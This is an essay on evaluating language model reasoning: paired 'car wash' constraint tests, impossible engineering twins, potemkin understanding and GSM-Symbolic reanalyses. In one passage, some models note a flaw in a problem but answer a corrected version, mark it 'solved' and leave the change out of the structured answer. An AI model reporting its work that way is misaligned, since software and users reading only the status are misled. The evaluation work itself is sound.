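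A more charitable reading of the owl example is that the answer was a reasonable guess. Someone who can't quite make out a word in a handwritten letter will choose one that makes sense, and will usually be right. In the calculation above, a decoder whose evidence favors the rare sentence by only 100 to 1 should still choose the common one. If messages occurred as often as they do in ordinary text, it would be right ten times out of eleven. It does badly on the test because the researchers deliberately included many improbable messages.

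Both readings can be correct, because they concern different terms in Bayes' rule. Favouring the common sentence is reasonable when a model decodes letters unreliably, but the unreliable decoding is itself a failure, since the cipher leaves no doubt about any letter. If models use the prior only to fill gaps, its influence should vanish once they decode every letter reliably. The almost perfect scores on number sequences fit this prediction.

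Other evidence is less favourable to the models. Musawi and Lu found cases in which GPT-4o's written reasoning was correct but its final answer was wrong. When they asked it to write out a table of letter substitutions first, the tables were correct, but with a shift of 9 only 2% of the final texts were correct. The figure was the same for English and nonsense words, so the main problem there was applying the table, not a preference for real words. Liu and colleagues found that a small Llama model scored higher on school arithmetic problems when they reduced λ and lower when they increased it, so the model relied too much on word frequency, at least on those problems.

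A comparison with people might help, as it did with believable conclusions, but McCoy and colleagues didn't test people on their tasks. They note that people also process probable sentences more easily and do better on practised tasks. Still, they expect people to be less sensitive to probability than models, because people can apply a procedure deliberately.

Even the mistakes show some use of context. Simple word statistics would be enough to replace "owl" with "own", because "of their own" is such a common phrase, but replacing a word with a synonym takes more than that. In both cases the model relied on the surrounding text in a task where only the letters mattered. This reliance raises its score on ordinary messages, because a partly decoded sentence is often enough to guess the rest. On a cipher benchmark made up entirely of ordinary sentences, o1-preview would have scored about 92%,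 and its failure on more than half of the jumbled sentences would have gone unnoticed.

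## Questions that test whether answers fit together

In February 2026, four chat assistants failed a question much more ordinary than decoding a cipher. Someone asked them how to get a car washed: "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. The exchange spread across social media, and IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think* reports that AI sceptics there took it as confirmation that AI isn't so intelligent after all.

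The startup Opper then put the question to 53 models, and only five answered correctly every time. According to *"Car Wash" test with 53 models* (2026), GPT-5 was right in seven of ten attempts, while GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were never right. Opper also had 10,000 people answer the question, and 71.5% correctly chose to drive. Most models did worse. But the people who answered wrongly presumably know what a car wash is for, so one wrong answer doesn't show that a model lacks this knowledge.

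*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a right answer is ambiguous too. A model may answer "drive" because it has recognised that the car must be at the car wash, or because it has learned that driving is the safe answer to questions of this kind. Changing the purpose of the trip can distinguish these explanations. Someone who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash can walk there, so a model that considers whether the car is needed will change its answer, unlike one that simply favours driving.

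### Scoring the change in an answer

Li and colleagues call an unstated requirement, such as the need to bring the car, a hidden constraint. Each of their scenarios offers an easy option (walking) and a costlier one (driving) that makes sense only because of the constraint. In the active version the constraint applies. In the removed version, a small edit has taken it away. They measure how often a model picks the costlier option in each version and subtract:

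p_A = P(costlier option | active version)

p_R = P(costlier option | removed version)

S = p_A − p_R

S, called selectivity, is 1 for a model that always adapts its choice to the constraint and 0 for one that always drives, always walks or chooses at random. An ordinary benchmark would contain only active versions and report p_A, so a model that always drives would score 100%.

To compare the two approaches on one scale, the researchers average a model's accuracy on the two versions:

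paired accuracy = ½ × [p_A + (1 − p_R)]

Subtracting this from p_A gives the amount by which ordinary accuracy overstates paired accuracy:

p_A − paired accuracy = ½ × [p_R − (1 − p_A)]

Here p_R is how often the model acts on a constraint that isn't there, and 1 − p_A is how often it misses one that is. Ordinary accuracy overstates performance whenever a model acts on absent constraints more often than it misses real ones. A model with a p_A of 0.95 and a p_R of 0.25 has a selectivity (S) of 0.70 and a paired accuracy of 0.85, so its ordinary score is 0.10 too high. Twin scoring of Winograd schemas follows the same principle, but reporting S with p_A and p_R also shows which way a model errs.

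### One hundred matched pairs

Edits that change the right answer and nothing else are hard to find. Li and colleagues started with 141 candidate scenarios, which they drafted with help from Claude. In one, the edit replaces a couch with a lamp, which is light enough to carry, while the goal, the question and the two options stay the same.

Five people judged each version of each scenario. They could choose either option, both, neither or "it depends". Within a round, no rater saw two versions of the same scenario, because someone who had just read one version would notice what had changed in the other. Two other people then compared the versions side by side to check that only the intended fact had changed.

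A scenario entered the benchmark, CORE-100, only if at least four of the five raters agreed on the answer and both checkers approved it. The raters also had to be fairly confident and find the text reasonably natural. The researchers lowered the naturalness threshold from 4 to 3 on a five-point scale because even the active versions averaged only 3.96. They settled the rules before querying any model. They excluded scenarios with debatable constraints, such as one that assumed household bleach can't be used in a swimming pool. In the remaining 100 pairs, the two versions differ in length by a quarter of a word on average.

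In July 2026, ten models answered each version seven times by choosing between options labelled A and B.

| Model | p_A | p_R | Selectivity | Overstatement by ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.055 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.043 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 0.080 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 0.092 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 | 0.090 |
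| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 | 0.083 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 | 0.075 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 | 0.056 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.111 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.099 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | 0.031 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint and ranks first by ordinary accuracy, but it also chose the costlier option in 18% of the trials where nothing required it, and it ranks fourth by selectivity. Ordinary accuracy overstated GPT-5.4's performance the most. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro was more selective than the human raters, by a margin well within the uncertainty of its own score. The raters' score is also biased upward, because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the scenarios. Applying the formula to the raters shows that ordinary accuracy overstates their performance a little too, though less than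 any model's.

These results reflect better on the models than the headline about the car wash suggests. If a model ignored the constraint and guessed, it would choose the easy option in the active version and the harder one in the removed version as often as it did the reverse. Across all ten models and 100 scenarios, there was only one case where a model usually gave this backwards pattern, so the constraint clearly influences the answers. Irrelevant additions, such as a remark about the colour of the couch's cover, changed the models' accuracy by at most about two points.

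The remaining errors are failures to respond to the fact that matters, whatever the reason for them. The removed versions leave little room for doubt, since at least four of five people agreed on the easy option in each. Caution may still explain why every model errs more in this direction. Driving to buy a gift card wastes a little petrol, while walking to have the car washed wastes the whole trip, so a model that is uncertain which situation it is in should lean towards driving.

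The original failure also persisted. In 16 of the scenarios, the constraint is that an object must be at the destination, as the car must. The average p_A was 0.73 on these and between 0.92 and 1.00 on the other kinds. GPT-5.4 chose the costlier option in only 47% of trials, though Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro always chose it. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, models chose to drive 46% of the time on average. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released newer models since July, so these scores may understate what the best current ones can do.

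### How the answer changes with distance

With access to a model's probabilities, researchers can vary a misleading cue in small steps instead of removing the constraint. Li and colleagues did this for seven open models by changing the distance d to the car wash:

s(d) = log p("walk") − log p("drive")

A positive score means that the model favours walking. They measured it at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is near. If the constraint fixed the decision, the curve for the car wash would be flat and below zero, because one has to drive there from any distance. If the constraint were only one influence among others, the curve would look like the one for coffee, moved down by some amount δ:

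s(d) for the car wash ≈ s(d) for coffee − δ

All seven models fitted the second description better. The table gives four of them.

| Model | Coffee, score at 10 m | Car wash, score at 10 m | Average δ | Favours driving to coffee from | Favours driving to car wash from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 4.9 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 2.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | 2.0 | never | 3 km |
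| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 2.5 | 500 m | 10 m |

At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B assigned "walk" over 4,000 times the probability of "drive" when the trip was for coffee, but only about 130 times when it was to the car wash. The purpose of the trip therefore made a large difference, though not enough to outweigh the short distance, and the model favoured walking to the car wash until the distance reached 2 kilometres.

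GPT-OSS-120B gave the right answer at every distance, so a benchmark with only this question would count it as a success. Li and colleagues think it was right because it has little preference for walking. It barely favoured walking to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so a shift of ordinary size was enough to make it choose driving. Their other results support this explanation. On the CORE-100 scenarios where an object has to be at the destination, the same model chose correctly in only 48% of trials.

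Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The two curves for each model had correlations of 0.80 to 0.97, but any two curves that fall steadily with distance will be highly correlated. The shift isn't very constant either, since for Qwen3-8B it is 8.8 at 10 metres but averages 4.9. A sloping curve isn't necessarily a mistake, because a model that accounts for the need to bring the car might still give driving a higher probability at 10 kilometres than at 10 metres. The stronger evidence is that six of the seven models changed their recommendation with distance, which should have had no bearing on it. The researchers also measured the probabilities of the two answers before the models had written any reasoning, so the scores describe the models' immediate answers.

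A constraint that only shifts the curve can still produce correct answers if the shift is large enough. In a similar test, the researchers varied the price at a cheaper shop that didn't offer the needed service. Five of six models rejected the cheaper shop at every price, even though the price affected their scores.

### Instructions that only seem to help

Paired scoring can also change the conclusion about a proposed remedy. One such remedy tells the model to list the conditions that must be met, then answer. On an earlier set of 500 questions by Li and colleagues, this raised the share that Llama 4 Scout got right in all ten attempts from 51.2% to 57.8%. But its score fell from 66.9% to 57.0% on the questions with a hidden constraint, which the instruction was meant to help with. The overall gain came from questions where the researchers had removed the constraint.

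The CORE-100 tests covered three instructions of this kind on four models. Only one of the twelve combinations produced a statistically reliable improvement, a gain of 0.04 in selectivity for DeepSeek R1. A fourth instruction, to imagine that the most obvious resource or place was unavailable, cut DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53. The model's p_A hardly changed, so measuring only ordinary accuracy would have missed the drop.

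Models that grade other models can introduce the same bias. GPT-5.4 graded answers to versions of the questions with the hidden constraint removed. It marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong when its instructions mentioned the constraint, and made no errors when they didn't.

### Engineering problems with an impossible twin

People who ask a model about a car wash may already know the answer, but someone who gives it an engineering problem may not notice that the problem makes no sense. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, tested whether models notice, using 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair has a solution. The other differs in a single number or assumption that makes the situation impossible, for example by putting a load on a beam greater than the one at which it would have collapsed.

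Two independent numerical methods had to agree on every answer to within one part in a million. A separate engineering program confirmed the flaws in three of the five problem types. Fourteen models, including some close to the current frontier, attempted the problems around the end of September 2026. Each reply had to end with a status of "solved" or "cannot solve", and the instructions did not mention that a problem might be flawed.

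In one pair of questions, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't hold it down, and the loads lift its left end by 3.49 millimetres. In the flawed version, a gauge shows the same end has moved down by 2.84 millimetres. GPT-6-Astra replied that the problem couldn't be solved because the calculated movement contradicts the gauge. Claude Haiku 4.5 based its answer on the gauge reading.

The table compares how many flawed twins some of the models rejected with how many of 25 separate, solvable problems they got right.

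| Model | Solvable problems solved (of 25) | Flawed twins rejected (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 25 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 | 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0 | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 2 |

Models that solved more problems generally rejected more flawed twins, with a rank correlation of 0.70 across the 14 models, but there were large exceptions. GPT-5.5 solved fewer problems than Claude Opus 4.8 but rejected four times as many flawed ones. A benchmark with only solvable problems would have ranked Claude Opus 4.8 higher, which is the wrong order for anyone whose problems might contain mistakes.

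GPT-OSS-120B's ten rejections of flawed twins show why the solvable twins are needed. The model also rejected 14 of the 30 solvable twins, always citing the difficulty of calculating by hand. Its selectivity would be 10/30 − 14/30, or about −0.13. The other 13 models seldom rejected a solvable twin, and in 275 of their 279 rejections of flawed twins, they named the flaw that Yang and Wang had planted.

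GPT-6-Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6-Sol rejected all 30 flawed twins. This is good evidence that they use the details of a problem. A model that only recognised the type of problem and applied the usual method would have treated both twins alike, because their wording is nearly identical. The evidence covers only five types of problem, though, and Yang and Wang chose those types partly because Claude Sonnet 5 had trouble with them.

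### Noticing a flaw and reporting it

A model can notice the flaw in a problem and still not reject it. Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 of the 90 flawed twins they received, but all 12 replies pointed out the flaw. In 11 of them, the model then answered a corrected version of the problem and marked the original as "solved". For the beam, Fable 5.1 wrote that the gauge reading was inconsistent with the rest of the problem, set the reading aside and gave the solution in which the end lifts off.

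An engineer who read that reply would learn that something was wrong with the gauge, but software that read only the status would not. In five of the 11 replies, the model explained the correction in prose but left it out of the structured answer that a program would use. Whether such a reply counts as a failure depends on who receives it, but it is hardly a failure to understand the problem.

Older models more often had real trouble with the flaw. In 14 of the 30 flawed twins, Claude Sonnet 5 made a check that should have revealed the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion. For example, it took the downward gauge reading as confirmation that the beam had stayed in contact with the bed. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned the flaw in eight of its 23 failures, but in five of those it still gave numbers for the impossible situation. AI models sorted the replies into these categories and no human expert checked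 their labels, but separate numerical checks supported the finding about corrected problems.

Yang and Wang then tested how much the required answer format matters. They replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason, but did not tell the model to look for defects. The last two columns count the pairs in which a model solved the solvable problem and rejected the flawed one.

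| Model | Flawed twins rejected, "cannot solve" | Flawed twins rejected, "flawed" | Both twins right, "cannot solve" | Both twins right, "flawed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 12 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 8 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 26 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 0 | 7 |

The new form nearly eliminated the failures to reject flawed twins, so models can't have failed mainly because they were unable to recognise the flaws. The form probably did more than give them a better word for what they had already noticed. Opus 4.8 hadn't mentioned the flaw in most of its earlier failures, so being asked about defects may have prompted it to look for them. But three of the four models solved fewer of the solvable twins with the new form. Sonnet 5.5, which already rejected most flawed twins, got slightly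 fewer pairs entirely right.

*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) describes similar behaviour with definitions that researchers had altered to make them wrong. Models sometimes noted a potential problem with a definition in their written reasoning but accepted it anyway. In other cases, background knowledge seems to have hidden the error. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, both with reasoning on, accepted a definition of "standby redundancy" that no longer specified which part of the system had to fail before the backup took over. According to the paper, the models filled in the missing phrase. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted an altered definition that at least one model without reasoning had rejected. Filling in missing words like this would be a mistake for a proofreader, but people do it all the time in conversation, and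 it requires knowing what the speaker meant.

### Potemkin understanding

A model can also explain a concept correctly but fail to apply it. When researchers asked GPT-4o what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, it correctly explained that the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. It then completed a poem with "soft" where a rhyme for "out" belonged. When they asked whether the two words rhyme, it correctly answered no.

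The example comes from Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They named the phenomenon after Potemkin villages, façades that supposedly made empty places look prosperous. They first explain why exams work for people. Nobody can check every way a student might use a concept, but people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, and a good exam catches all of them. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every example wrong in the same way, so a few questions will reveal the mistake.

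To make this precise, they define an interpretation f of a concept as a rule that assigns 1 to every string that fits the concept and 0 to every string that doesn't. The correct interpretation is f*. A keystone is a smallest set of questions K that only a correct human interpretation can pass:

if a person holds f, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in K, then f = f*

A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation passes the keystone but is wrong elsewhere:

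f(x) = f*(x) for every x in K, but f ≠ f*

An exam written for people is therefore a valid test for models if models misunderstand concepts only in the ways people do. If they have other misunderstandings, a model could pass the exam despite having one that no human examiner had thought to rule out. The exam would still be valid if it happened to catch these unfamiliar misunderstandings, but nobody could count on that without testing models separately. The argument doesn't depend on surface cues, since a model could pass an exam that had none and still have potemkin understanding.

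Mancoridis and colleagues looked for potemkins in two ways. In the first, they treated a correct definition as an initial sign that a model understood a concept. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined 94.2% of them correctly. The researchers then asked the models to use the concepts they had defined correctly, by classifying examples, writing examples that met extra conditions, and editing examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept.

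The second procedure needs no expert labels because models judge their own work. In a preliminary test of what the researchers call incoherence, a model writes something that is or isn't an example of a concept, then judges in a separate conversation whether the text fits the concept. In the main test, a model that has answered an MMLU question correctly writes five related questions. It answers each one, sometimes with a deliberate error, and later grades the answers without being told which contain errors. Every mismatch between a grade and whether the answer was meant to be correct counts as a potemkin.

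The researchers double the error rate wherever guessing would be right half the time, so a rate of 1 means performance no better than chance. The table shows the rates before doubling.

| Task | Reported rate | Share of answers wrong or in conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying examples | 0.55 | 27.5% |
| Writing examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Judging own examples (incoherence) | 0.22 | 11% |
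| Grading own answers to related questions | 0.62 | 31% |

The conference version of the paper gives 0.44 as the overall rate for classification, but the rates it lists for the seven models average 0.55.

### Objections to the potemkin rates

Critics object that the doubling makes the figures look worse than they are, and they are partly right. Doubling is a reasonable correction for guessing, and for two equally common answers the result equals 1 − κ, where κ is the corrected score that Pacchiardi and colleagues used. But a reader who sees a "potemkin rate" of 0.55 will naturally think that models got more than half of the answers wrong, when they got a little over a quarter wrong. The researchers also put doubled and undoubled rates in the same table, which makes classification look like the hardest of the three tasks, although models made fewer errors on it than on the other two. Some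 critics have halved every figure, which is a mistake for writing and editing because the researchers hadn't doubled those rates.

A more basic objection is that a correct definition may not be a keystone even for people, since students often memorise definitions they can't apply. In Lampinen and colleagues' study, most people chose the wrong cards on the card task, although they could presumably have explained the rule. Mancoridis and colleagues gave no human comparison on their tasks, and rely instead on examples of errors that they think no person who understood the concept would make. Some of these examples are persuasive. GPT-4o correctly stated that any two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third, then proposed a triangle with sides of 7, 4 and 2.

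This objection doesn't restore confidence in benchmarks, because if people can pass exams without understanding the subject, exams are weaker evidence of understanding for both people and models.

Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of the objection by making the keystone stricter. They required up to four correct classifications as well as a correct definition, then checked whether the model could classify ten more examples without a mistake. In the conference version, they report that the share of concepts that passed rose from 0.19 to 0.40. They call this a modest gain, but ten out of ten is a demanding standard. If its errors were independent, a model that was right 85% of the time would pass for only about a fifth of the concepts, and one that was right 91% of the time would pass for about two fifths.

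Some failures may also occur because the model lacks another skill the task requires, even though it understands the concept. GPT-4o defined a haiku correctly, then completed a first line as "Old man", which has two syllables instead of five. A model that handles text in tokens may be bad at counting syllables even if it knows how many there should be. The mistake would still matter to someone who wanted a haiku, but fixing it might require better counting rather than a better understanding of haiku. Poor syllable counting can't explain the triangle error.

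The two self-judging tests also rank models differently, so they lack convergent validity. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 were by far the most incoherent of nine models when they judged their own examples, at 0.64 and 0.61, but had two of the three lowest rates when they graded their own answers to related questions. The reasoning model o3-mini was almost perfectly coherent, at 0.03, but its rate on the grading test was 0.66. At least one of the tests must therefore depend heavily on something other than how consistent a model's understanding is.

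Mancoridis and colleagues describe the grading result as a lower bound on the potemkin rate, since it doesn't count cases where a model wrongly approves its own wrong answer. That holds only if every disagreement reveals a misunderstanding, but a slip in arithmetic or an unclear question written by the model would also produce one. Developers have since replaced all the models in the study, so its rates describe only older models. The argument about exams doesn't depend on those models and applies to any model that might misunderstand a concept in an unfamiliar way.

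### Consistent errors and noisy answers

Answers can fit together and still be wrong. Someone who believes that the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will write a poem with eight there, recognise it as a haiku and pass the incoherence test. Mancoridis and colleagues designed that test to separate confused interpretations from wrong but consistent ones. A low incoherence score such as o3-mini's is therefore evidence against confusion, but it doesn't show whether the interpretation is correct. Checking that requires comparing the model's answers with an outside answer, such as a rater's choice or an engineering calculation.

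Asking a model the same question again won't necessarily reveal a mistake, either. On CORE-100, Claude Opus 4.6 usually chose the costlier option in both versions of 19 scenarios. Its errors were also very stable. In seven attempts at each of the 400 questions, including those with added clauses, it was right either all seven times or no more than four times.

Inconsistency can arise by chance. A model normally picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed, so its answer to the same question may vary. Suppose it gets each of two linked questions right 90% of the time, independently. Its answers will then conflict in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of cases, even if the link between the questions causes no extra errors. To allow for this, researchers can repeat each question and count only the conflicts that go beyond the variation between repeats. The incoherence test compares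 a single piece of writing with a single later judgement, so some of its 11% may be due to chance.

Repeated runs can also differ by more than chance would explain if each answer were independent. In three runs, Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of Yang and Wang's 30 flawed twins, an average of 87%. In a fourth run with the same instructions, about a day after the first collection, it rejected 12. If it had an independent 87% chance of rejecting each twin, a result that low would be practically impossible. It still solved 28 of the 30 solvable twins, so it hadn't lost the ability to do the calculations. Yang and Wang couldn't tell whether Anthropic had changed the model behind the service or whether the model's runs vary more than the first three suggested. In the first collection, Opus 5 had rejected 23 flawed twins and Opus 4.8 had rejected 7, a difference that passed a strict statistical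 test on the pairs set aside for that test. In the repeat, Opus 5 rejected 12 and Opus 4.8 rejected 9.

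## Altered versions of known problems

A model that solves a familiar problem may have worked out the answer or recalled it from its training data. Changing the numbers in the problem makes the remembered answer wrong, but a correct method of solving it still works. Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple used this idea in October 2024 to build GSM-Symbolic, the arithmetic test that Fodor cites as evidence that models rely on shallow heuristics.

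They started from GSM8K, a public set of about 8,500 word problems at grade-school level. They turned 100 of these into templates and generated 50 variants from each by changing names and numbers, which made 5,000 questions. In one of them, Liam hires a luxury car from 3 PM to 9 PM and gets one hour free. He pays $13 for the first paid hour and twice that for each later hour. If h is the length of the hire in hours, f the number of free hours and p the price of the first paid hour, then:

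cost = p + 2p × (h − f − 1)

For Liam, this is 13 + 26 × 4 = $117.

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models and reported that they were consistently less accurate on the variants than on the original questions. Adding clauses with irrelevant numbers cut accuracy by up to 65%. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. They concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning and matched patterns from their training. Developers have since replaced all 25 models, but people still cite the results in arguments about current ones.

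Gemma 2 27B scored 92% on the original problems and 88.3% on the variants. A model that only repeated memorized answers would have got nearly all the variants wrong, so Gemma must have applied some method to numbers it hadn't seen. The remaining dispute is about how general such methods are, and whether the lower score on the variants shows that memory helped with the originals.

A lower score on the variants can have several causes:

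accuracy on originals − accuracy on variants = help from memory + extra difficulty of the variants + effect of any change in format + chance

Only the first term is evidence of memorisation. The variants may also need harder arithmetic. In other tests, researchers change the layout or the scoring along with the problem, as Gevers and colleagues did when they reworded WinoGrande.

### Fifty versions of one question

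Chance affects the results more than it would with 5,000 unrelated questions, because versions of the same problem test much the same thing. For example, a model that misunderstands "twice the cost" will probably get all 50 versions of Liam's problem wrong because of that one weakness.

A standard formula gives the number of independent questions that would carry as much information:

effective number = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

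Here n is the total number of questions, counting every version, m is the number of versions of each question, and ρ is the correlation between a model's results on two versions of the same question. With 100 questions in 50 versions each, n is 5,000, and the effective number of questions is 5,000 if ρ is 0, 196 if ρ is 0.5, and 100 if ρ is 1.

A model's results on different versions of the same question are closely related. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) reports that Gemma 2 27B got either every version right or every version wrong for 56 of the 100 questions. The comparison also depends on the model's score on the original questions, each of which it answers only once. If its true accuracy is 60%, chance alone will typically move its score on 100 original questions by about five points, however many variants the researchers add.

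Długosz and colleagues repeated the comparison with a method that takes the grouping into account. For each language model, they fitted this equation:

log [P(right) / P(wrong)] = a + b × variant + u(question)

"Variant" is 0 for an original and 1 for a variant. The last term, u, is a random effect that gives each of the 100 questions its own difficulty, so b measures how much harder a variant is than its original. To estimate the uncertainty in b, they drew 100 questions at random, allowing repeats and keeping all versions of a question together, then refitted the equation, and repeated this 2,000 times. They called a drop significant if fewer than 2.5% of the usable estimates showed a rise instead.

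The test covered 20 of the original 25 models, all with publicly downloadable weights and between 2 and 27 billion parameters. Nineteen did worse on the variants, and the average drop across the 20 was 5.3 points. But the drop was statistically significant for only eight models. With 20 tests at the 5% level, one would expect about one false positive even if the variants made no difference. After correction for multiple tests, only the drop for phi-2, a small Microsoft model, remained significant. Its accuracy fell from 60.0% to 39.7%.

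This result weakens claims about individual models more than the claim that models in general did worse on the variants. A drop can be real without being statistically significant. Llama 3 8B Instruct lost 7.1 points, for example, and a test with only 100 originals could easily miss a real effect of that size. Nineteen of the 20 models also changed in the same direction, which is striking, but they all answered the same 100 originals. If those happened to be easier than their variants, nearly every model would seem to get worse.

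### Larger numbers in the variants

The originals do seem to have been easier in one respect, the size of their numbers. Długosz and colleagues counted the whole numbers in both sets of questions and found larger ones in the variants, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that "overall, the range of numbers does not increase significantly". At the size where the two sets differ most, the share of numbers below that size is 12 percentage points higher in the originals.

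They report a p-value below 0.001 for this difference, but their test treats every number in the 5,000 variants as independent, even though the variants come from only 100 templates. The difference between these two sets is still real, because they counted the numbers in all the questions.

They then measured how demanding the numbers in each question are:

γ = Σ log₁₀(number)

Liam's problem contains 3, 9, 1 and 13, so its γ is about 2.5. If the first paid hour cost $130 instead of $13, γ would rise by 1. The researchers added γ to the equation and checked whether the variants were still harder than the originals. The table shows the eight models with significant drops. An odds ratio of 0.5 means the odds of a right answer are half as high on a variant as on its original.

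| Model | Originals | Variants | Odds ratio (p) | Odds ratio after controlling for number size (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60.0% | 39.7% | 0.23 (<0.001) | 0.31 (<0.001) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.0% | 61.1% | 0.43 (0.024) | 0.40 (0.013) |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.0% | 47.4% | 0.49 (0.026) | 0.45 (0.013) |
| Mathstral 7B | 82.0% | 75.1% | 0.47 (0.042) | 0.49 (0.046) |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0% | 79.4% | 0.33 (0.013) | 0.59 (0.239) |
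| Gemma 2B | 19.0% | 12.0% | 0.42 (0.030) | 0.49 (0.081) |
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 31.0% | 22.8% | 0.50 (0.043) | 0.58 (0.133) |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 36.0% | 27.5% | 0.50 (0.025) | 0.66 (0.207) |

Four of the eight drops were no longer significant after this adjustment for number size, but larger numbers don't necessarily explain all four. The odds ratio for Gemma 2B only moved from 0.42 to 0.49, which was enough to make a borderline result non-significant. Number size accounts for more of the drop in Phi-3.5-mini, and for none of it in Gemma 2 9B or Llama 3 8B.

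The researchers also tried four other prompt formats on these eight models. Two asked for a solution in ordinary language, and two asked for a short Python program, which a computer then ran. Phi-2 still did significantly worse on the variants when it answered in ordinary language, but the difference disappeared when it wrote programs (63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the variants with the simpler format). This suggests that much of its trouble was with arithmetic. But some of its errors were in method. On Liam's problem, it doubled the price every hour instead of once and kept adding hours after the forty-fifth.

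Five of the eight models showed no significant drop in any of the new formats. Długosz and colleagues take this as a sign that the models partly relied on superficial patterns, though they can't rule out extreme sensitivity to formatting. The drops could also have shrunk for a statistical reason. These models were picked because each had shown a significant drop, and a drop that is partly due to luck tends to shrink when measured again. For Llama 3 8B, the new formats in ordinary language were hardly a fair test, because its accuracy on the originals fell from 55% to about 20% and it often gave no answer at all.

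The researchers left out the original study's four proprietary models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1-mini and o1-preview) because of cost and practicality. They also left out the questions with irrelevant clauses, which had produced the largest drops.

### When an irrelevant clause might be relevant

A rerun posted on an online forum in March 2026 fills some of the gaps. Its author tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 of the variants, ten for each template. Apple hadn't released its questions with irrelevant clauses, so the author had Claude Opus 4.6 write new ones, of which 945 were usable. With these clauses, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study.

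However, many of the clauses were arguably relevant. One said that some of a basketball player's three-point baskets had later been reclassified as two-pointers, which would plausibly change the total. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the 945 clauses to be truly irrelevant. One of these described a discount on purchases of 50 or more when the customer was buying fewer. On those 117 questions, each model's score fell by 0 to 2 points, a drop indistinguishable from zero.

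On this account, the models sensibly guessed that the person asking wouldn't mention a number for no reason. GSM-Symbolic counted this guess as an error, but it shows sensitivity to the clause's meaning. The models ignored the clauses that clearly didn't matter, so an extra number alone can't have misled them.

The rerun also has weaknesses. A clause that one AI model classifies as clearly irrelevant may just be one that AI models easily ignore. A second check by Claude Opus 4.6 kept 36% of the clauses, compared with 12% in the first, and the two checkers agreed poorly (κ = 0.32). The drop was still indistinguishable from zero with either selection. Nobody outside Apple can tell how many of the original clauses had the same problem.

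Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, returned to the same 100 problems and altered them in seven ways, each at five levels. The changes included paraphrases, misspellings, new layouts and irrelevant sentences, and automatic checks removed versions that no longer met the requirements. There were 4,473 questions in the end. To show where a model starts to fail, Golsefid defines its collapse point as the lowest level k at which its accuracy drops below 80% of its accuracy on the unaltered problems:

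collapse point = min {k : accuracy at level k < 0.8 × accuracy on the originals}

A model that gets 95% of the originals right counts as collapsing at the first level where it scores below 76%. The stronger of the four models handled changes to wording, spelling and layout well. Gemini 2.5 Flash also coped with irrelevant sentences and padding, but GPT-4o-mini did not. This fits the view that vulnerability to irrelevant material is mainly a weakness of particular models rather than of language models in general.

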